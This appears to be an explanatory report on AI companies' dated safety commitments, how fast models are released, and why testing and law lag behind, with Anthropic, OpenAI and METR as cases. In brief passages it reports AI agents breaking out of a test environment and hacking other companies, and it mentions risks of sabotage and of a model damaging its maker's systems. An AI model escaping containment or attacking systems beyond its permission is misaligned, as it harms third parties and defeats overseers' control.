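# Timelines for AI safety commitments and the pace of model releases

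## What is a dated AI safety commitment?

A dated AI safety commitment is a public promise to do something about the risks of artificial intelligence by a stated time. AI companies make many of these promises voluntarily, and governments impose others by law. The company may have to run a test, produce a report, put a security measure in place or hold back a model. The deadline may be a calendar date, a recurring interval or an event such as the release of a new model.

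Most of the promises concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Documents define these models differently, which affects which models a promise covers. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies signed, frontier AI has to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Seven companies had made earlier promises to the White House in 2023 about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The Seoul wording would therefore cover a new model that only matched the most advanced ones, while the White House wording, read literally, would not.

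Companies usually set out their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will measure and respond to severe risks from their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had one since September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which makes its dates fairly easy to follow.

### From pretraining to release

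Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a model's training, and it uses a very large body of data. Further training then turns the result into something like an assistant. A safety duty can fall due before either stage begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law require AI companies to assess risks each time they start to train a new frontier model.

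Anthropic's system card for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a good record of what happens next. A system card is the document a company publishes, usually at release, about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic saved copies of the model, called snapshots, during training and evaluated several of them. Outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model for risks that included cyberattacks and loss of control. It matters which snapshot outside testers get, because further training can change the model after they finish. Ee and O'Brien noted that in the White House promises, the companies had agreed to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but had not made clear whether outside experts would get the version about to be released or an earlier one.

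Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it. Early signs suggested that Mythos Preview had very strong capabilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. So, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. The system card came out on April 7, according to *Overview*, a wiki about the card. Anthropic's staff therefore used the model for six weeks before outsiders had a system card for it, and a commitment tied only to publication or release would not have covered that period.

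A company can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cybersecurity work and did not offer it to the public. It noted that its safety framework had not required this restriction. The first model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, followed on June 9. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model launched with safeguards that send questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

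Developers continue to upgrade models after release. Anthropic dated the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 September 1 and announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In this line of models alone, the release cadence, or time between new models, was twelve weeks and then about ten. Each upgrade needs its own tests, and some duties continue for as long as a model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes developers combining safeguards during training and deployment with monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of any one does less harm.

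Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. A system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. In the September card, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as low, having earlier rated it very low, and referred to its August Risk Report for the reason.

### Four ways to attach time to a promise

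A dated goal is a promise to achieve a result by a set date. On its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic set a deadline of December 15, 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such deadlines don't depend on what the models can do, so a goal due in January keeps that date even if a much stronger model appears in October.

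A recurring interval requires a company to repeat a task after a fixed time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If a model is released just after one report, the next may be nearly six months away. The two Fable upgrades of autumn 2026 came less than three months apart.

The policy addresses that gap with a trigger, an event that starts a duty. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal deployment could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes that determination, not on the first day of use.

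Changing the event that starts the countdown moves the deadline, even if the number of days stays the same. Anthropic had promised to update the public version of Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Since July 2026, the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification. It also means that the time between rewriting the text and deploying the model no longer counts toward the 90 days.

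The fourth device is the waiting period, a minimum time that must pass after a company has trained a model before it may use the model for a given purpose. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future models, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). Unlike dated goals, intervals and triggers, which set deadlines for safety work, a waiting period sets the earliest time a company may use the model for that purpose, and does not itself require any safety work in the meantime. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a similar worry about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that companies need to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which still seemed to him to be missing.

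### What kind of promise, and who can change it

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0, and that description still stands in version 3.4. The practical difference from a legal duty is that the company can change the commitment itself, whereas it can lobby against a statute but not amend it. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy, and the company need only publish the text by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise has to establish first which version was in force.

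A waiting period can be voluntary or required by law. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is an experiment it imposed on itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that legislation start with 60 to 90 days and allow a qualified agency to lengthen the period.

Voluntary promises also vary in firmness. Anthropic describes the goals on its Roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its own progress. Such a goal is weaker than a company's flat statement that it will do something, which is in turn weaker than a law with a penalty.

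Commitments also differ in whether they promise a document or a safeguard. The Seoul signatories committed to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and anyone can check whether they did. In the same text, they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. This second commitment has no date, and to check it an outsider would need to know how large the risks are and whether the safeguards work. A company could meet every publication deadline without making its models any safer, or put an excellent safeguard in place that it never promised.

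Anthropic's framework has contained both sorts of commitment, in changing proportions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In version 3.0, it dropped its commitment to pause and introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

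A company misses a date if the date passes with the work unfinished and the company has given no public notice beforehand. Anthropic disclosed a small case in October 2024, saying it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It said it had used the extra days to draw out the model's abilities more fully, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

A date is revised if the company openly changes it before it arrives. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the first phase of a security project was due, Anthropic moved the date to September 30, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of old Roadmap entries. A date is abandoned if the company withdraws the goal without setting a new date. Anthropic did this on October 19, 2026 with a goal about Claude's constitution. That goal had been due on October 1, so whether to record a miss as well depends on how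 much of the work Anthropic had finished by then.

Revised dates are worth distinguishing from missed ones because a company that announces a revision in advance gives outsiders an explanation to examine and a chance to object, which a company that silently misses a date does not. But a company that revises early and often can avoid ever missing a date, so a count of missed dates is a poor measure of how much work arrived when the company first said it would.

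### How the promises spread, 2023–2026

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced the White House commitments, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19. Later that year, at the Bletchley summit in Britain, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

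The Seoul commitments followed on May 21, 2024, and gave the signatories a shared deadline for their frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organizations had joined by February 7, 2025. Meanwhile, the European Union, California and New York passed laws with their own dates.

In February 2026 Anthropic added the Roadmap, with its target dates, and the recurring Risk Reports. By the start of September it had also temporarily changed its pace of development, and some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. That month Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of recommendations, supported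 embedded evaluators like those he had proposed. At the end of November Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period and postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

The early promises were mostly about what companies would test, share and publish. By late 2026 some promises were about speed itself, out of concern about governance lag, the time between when a new model or capability appears and when the tests, safeguards or rules meant for it are in place. The remaining questions are how a company or legislature can set a timetable for safety work when the models keep changing, why governance lags behind them, and what the dates published so far have achieved.

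## How far does governance lag behind model releases, and why?

How far governance lags depends on how often companies release new models and how long it takes to test them or write rules for them. Release frequency is easier to measure because companies announce their releases.

### How often companies release models

How far governance lags depends heavily on what counts as a release. Anthropic's *Release notes* list eight model launches between February 5 and September 1, 2026, a median of 24 days apart. Some were cheaper models that followed a stronger one, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as close to Fable 5 at half the price.

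The table below uses a stricter rule. It counts each new numbered version of a company's strongest publicly available general-purpose model, dated from the first day the public could use it, even as a preview. It excludes limited launches such as Mythos Preview, smaller models, coding models and updates that only adjust a model's style. For Google, the table counts the first model of each generation, because several of its 2026 generations appeared as Flash models, its faster and cheaper line.

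| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini 1.0 (Dec 6) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 (Apr 9), Gemini 2.0 (Dec 11) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 2.5 (Mar 25), Gemini 3 (Nov 18) |
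| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (spring), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 (by October), GPT-6.2 (Nov 17) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 3.1 (Feb 19), Gemini 3.5 (May 19), Gemini 3.6 (Jul 21), Gemini 3.8 (by October), Gemini 4 (by October) |

The dates come from launch announcements and company logs, including Google's list of changes to the Gemini API and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no launch entry for GPT-5.5, and the copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* has none for GPT-6, so the table can only place those two models between the releases before and after them. The table dates GPT-5.6 from its wider rollout on July 9, although it began as a limited release two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI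 upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*.

These are the median gaps in weeks, with each gap assigned to the year of the later model:

| Company | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 | 14 | 9–12 |
| Anthropic | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Google | 30 | 24 | 9–13 |

The median gap between releases was four to seven months in 2023–24 and two or three months by 2026. Each median is based on only two to six gaps, so a difference of a week or two means little, but the fall is large at all three companies. The 2026 ranges for OpenAI and Google allow for every possible release date of the models without an exact one. Counting more models would make the 2026 gaps even shorter. If GPT-5.3-Codex and the mid-range GPT-6.1 Terra are included, OpenAI's average gap from February to November was under seven weeks.

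### How long testing, standards and laws take

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

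When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but the complaint was about how long people had to do the testing. The drop from six months to one week is very large, although the Financial Times compared one of the longest known test periods with some of the shortest, and a company that automates its tests can run the same ones in less time. OpenAI's median time between releases was also falling.

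The timing of outside reviews is better documented. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. On March 12, METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review took about four weeks, and by then there was a newer version of the report, dated March 3, to review too. On May 8, three weeks after Opus 4.7 went on sale, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, whose argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

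The longest wait was for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. In those 16 weeks Anthropic launched Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and it launched Fable 5.2 four days after the review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding would have been more useful in July. All three reviews assessed documents after the fact and did not delay any release, so they show how late an independent opinion can arrive, not how long testing before release takes.

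Standards and laws are slower again, by about a factor of ten. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. California was much quicker with SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models that was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later.

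| Step | Time taken | New models in that time, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tests reported at OpenAI, 2025 | under 1 week | 0.1 |
| METR's review of the February 11 sabotage report | 4 weeks | 0.4 |
| METR's review of the July 15 models | 16 weeks | 1.6 |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | about 1 year | 5 |
| A typical ISO standard | about 3 years | 16 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, proposal to application | 4 years and 3 months | 22 |

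The last column uses Anthropic's 2026 release gap for every step, including those that started when gaps were longer, so it shows how the same procedures would compare with the pace of releases if they began now.

### A worked example with Little's law

Little's law is a result from the study of queues, proved by the operations researcher John Little in 1961. It relates the number of items in progress to how often they arrive and how long each one takes:

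items in progress = arrival rate × time each takes

The law holds for long-run averages, even if items arrive irregularly, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing. Suppose a company releases a model every 6 weeks and a full outside review of each model takes 15 weeks from the day of release. The arrival rate is one-sixth of a model per week, so the average number under review is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. If a model is released in week 0, its review comes out in week 15, after the company has released two newer models in weeks 6 and 12.

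A single team that reviews one model at a time would finish a review every 15 weeks while a new model arrived every 6, so its backlog would grow by about five models a year. Three teams would be enough to keep up. The table shows what else could change.

| Illustrative case | Reviews start | Each review takes | Average in progress | Newer models before a review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | every 6 weeks | 15 weeks | 2.5 | 2 |
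| Six teams, each on a separate model | every 6 weeks | 15 weeks | 2.5 | 2 |
| Shorter tests | every 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 0.8 | 0 |
| One review for each pair of models | every 12 weeks | 15 weeks | 1.25 | 2, one of them covered by the review |
| Slower releases | every 16 weeks | 15 weeks | 0.9 | 0 |

Going from three teams to six doesn't reduce the delay here, because each review still takes 15 weeks. Extra reviewers shorten a review only if they split the work on one model, for example with one team testing for cyberattack skills while another tests for biological risks. Funding more evaluators can therefore clear a backlog, but every review may still be out of date when it is published.

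Reviewing a family of models together halves the number of reviews. This works only if the later model is similar enough to the earlier one for the results to still apply, which someone has to check. If tests are short enough or releases are slow enough, each review ends before the next model appears. But shorter tests may find fewer problems, and slower releases cost the company money.

If a law made the company wait for the review before releasing a model, an average of 2.5 models would still be under review. The public would no longer use unreviewed models, but the company's staff might, unless the law also covered internal deployment.

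A model can also be withdrawn before a slow review ends. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026, and on December 1 it announced that it was retiring Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family. From December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, software that requests Argon will get Carbon instead. A 15-week review of Argon that started in October would be published after customers had lost access to the model.

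### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people who want to control a technology face a dilemma. While the technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU's AI Act shows how model releases can outpace legislation. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added such duties during negotiations, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI is also now deeply embedded in the economy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent, so a government that wanted to slow AI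 down in 2026 would have to consider the effect on pensions as well as on technology companies.

Gary Marchant, a law professor, used the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book for the growing gap between new technologies and the law. He argued that the gap grows because legislators write most laws as if technology stood still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws are getting slower. Better information would help with the ignorance Collingridge described, but a slow legislature could know exactly what to do and still take years to do it.

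In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimates that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also admits that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic did not know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei runs a company that AI regulation would govern, but he is arguing for stricter rules.

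California shows that a legislature can enact a law in a year if the law mainly requires disclosure, so slow institutions cannot fully explain the lag, even in legislation. Neither Collingridge nor Marchant explains why a company would give its own testers days instead of months, since a company can change its test schedule whenever it likes.

### Competition

Competition helps explain why governance lags behind model releases. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" when Axios reported on it. The petition cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, but if all of them race, they end up worse off than if all had slowed down.

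The release dates are consistent with this. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both launched on February 5, 2026. In November, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 appeared within nine days. Such clusters would occur if companies watched their rivals closely, but also if they all wanted to launch before the end of the year.

AI companies can delay despite competition. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies in July, according to Axios, and Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public that spring though no rule required it. Both companies remained at the frontier. It is also convenient for a company to believe that it can't slow down unless everyone does. Still, competition puts a company at a disadvantage for every week it spends testing, whether or not the tests find anything.

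### Thresholds that are hard to measure

When the trigger for a safety duty is a level of capability and nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, the duty may start late, even if every deadline after that is strict. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good example. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions:

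- Overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Neither can be measured directly. The first requires a single number for "capabilities" and a choice of baseline period, and the second requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

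In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. By early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it might "imminently" meet the factor-of-two threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

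I don't think anyone needs to have acted in bad faith for this to happen.

The 0.03 shortfall is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the date the threshold counts as crossed depends largely on who is judging.

Measuring models' capabilities is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of two headline findings from METR's tests of public models. One reason is that models can now do longer tasks. METR rates models by how long their tasks would take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the figure was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Evaluators need tasks of known length, and timing a 12-hour task takes 12 hours of a skilled person's time. The best models may then complete nearly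 all of the tasks, and tasks that they all complete can't distinguish between them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps build the next model, the lag can grow even if testers and legislators work as fast as before. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks between August and October, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

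Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

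Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate.

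Cotra reasons that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labor. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each had contributed half, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Each step adds uncertainty, and Cotra stresses that the true figure could be well above or below ten.

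Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different interpretation, in which there was a single jump with Mythos and progress otherwise continued at the same rate as before. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so a regulator who followed only public releases could have missed it.

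Anthropic's median gap between releases fell from 16 weeks to 11 by 2025, mostly before the acceleration that METR estimated, and barely changed in 2026. So AI-driven research does not explain why Anthropic's releases became more frequent, though it may have made each release a bigger step. At 1.9 times the old pace, a 15-week review now spans as much progress as 28 weeks did before. Reviewers could therefore fall further behind even if a company released models no more often.

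AI can also speed up testing, which may reduce some of the lag. But a company can use its best internal models for research months before outside evaluators can use anything as strong, so there is no reason to expect research and testing to speed up equally.

### The case for late rules

A lag can be justified, because rules written before the risks are clear may make companies spend time on the wrong tests. Amodei says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first. He argues that detailed legislation in 2023–24 had a high risk of imposing pointless requirements and missing the most important dangers, while transparency laws would produce the evidence for better rules later. He now wants mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

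This is a good argument for waiting to decide what a test should contain, but a much weaker one for waiting to build the capacity to test, since evaluators will need staff, access and practice whatever the rules require. Waiting also helps only if harm arrives gradually enough to learn from. With a risk such as an engineered pandemic, the evidence that would justify a rule could be the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

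AI companies are also subject to existing law before any AI-specific statute passes. In the United States, people can already sue over harm caused by a company's carelessness or by a defective product, and courts can apply those rules to a model from the day it is released. The standard of reasonable care can also change as the industry learns, without new legislation.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works poorly if the party responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both are plausible for the most severe AI risks. A catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Existing law therefore covers a good part of the gap for ordinary harms while specific rules catch up, but much less of it for the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks mostly address.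 Reviewing a model two releases late is also most dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic.

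## How can a company tie safety work to a timetable?

The early safety frameworks tied safety work mostly to what a company's models could do, rather than to dates. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, explained the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would first have to make it very hard for ordinary users to get that help.

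Anthropic has described its original policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The format spread, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published policy.

An if-then commitment doesn't need a date. The company doesn't have to predict when a capability will arrive or pay for safeguards its models don't need yet. But someone has to notice when the condition is met, and that person usually works for the company that made the commitment.

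### Anthropic's current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines recurring intervals with several triggers.

| What starts the clock | What is due | Who decides that it has started |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a Risk Report | The next Risk Report, three to six months later | Nobody has to, because the date is public |
| Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | A published analysis of the new model's risks | Anthropic |
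| A finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research | A published analysis within 30 days | Anthropic |
| Submission to the board of a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model | The full text to an outside reviewer within a week, with a request for public comments 30 days later | Anthropic |
| About a year since the last check on procedures | An outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Anthropic, since the interval is approximate |

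Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make most of these decisions. The officer settles questions of interpretation, and both give final approval to each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that rival models pose anyway.

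Anyone can check the interval between Risk Reports. Since July 2026, however, a report has only had to cover Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that its staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. If a report has a coverage date of January 1 and comes out on January 31, the next one is due by July 31. A model released on January 2 might not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months. At one release every ten weeks, the company would have launched two or three more models by then.

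The separate analyses should fill that gap for the most important models, but only if Anthropic correctly judges how much stronger each model is. A system card can count as a public analysis, so each card also raises the level that the next model must exceed to require a separate analysis. A long series of small improvements might therefore never require one, which is a good reason to have regularly scheduled reports as well.

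Outsiders have little chance of catching a misjudgment about an internal model, because they may not know that the model exists. At a minimum, the policy requires a Risk Report to include any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Employees provide another check, since Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Until July, it had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance.

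Anthropic can only ask outside reviewers to finish within 30 days, since it can't make an independent organization meet a deadline. METR's November review came more than two months after the August Risk Report.

Two of Anthropic's triggers for delaying development depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It then promises to delay as needed to match those competitors' safety measures. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. For example, clear evidence of a lead would have been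 hard to find in November 2026, when three companies launched new models within nine days.

### The older rules on training compute

Until February 2026, Anthropic also tied its tests to growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements made to a model after pretraining. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase.

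Anthropic's first policy paired this rule with a safety buffer. A model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous threshold. Since the next tests came after a fourfold increase, no model should have crossed the threshold between two rounds.

The time until the next test depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months until the next test = 12 × ln(4) ÷ ln(growth per year)

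The current policy uses ninefold yearly growth as an example of a normal pace. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year, because the company makes two years' progress in one.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to a fourfold increase | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold a year | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

At the faster pace, a rule based on compute automatically triggers tests sooner. If tests were six months apart, the model would grow ninefold between them, which is more than the sixfold buffer.

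In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer. It admitted in its log of updates in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Compute was also becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

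In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced these rules with the Risk Reports and separate analyses. The company must now judge whether a model is "significantly more capable" instead of calculating whether effective compute has grown fourfold. The new rule can account for improvements from any source, but it is harder to show that a company has broken it.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a safety review when the company plans to deploy a model that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold. Staff run automated tests before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient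 safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. Until it had specified them, the framework's instruction was to "halt further development". OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far, but in August 2026 a model called Astra got there first:

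- **August 7:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls.
- **August 18:** OpenAI still had to revise the framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, remained on hold.
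- **August 28:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **September 1:** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did have Critical capability and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **September 3:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

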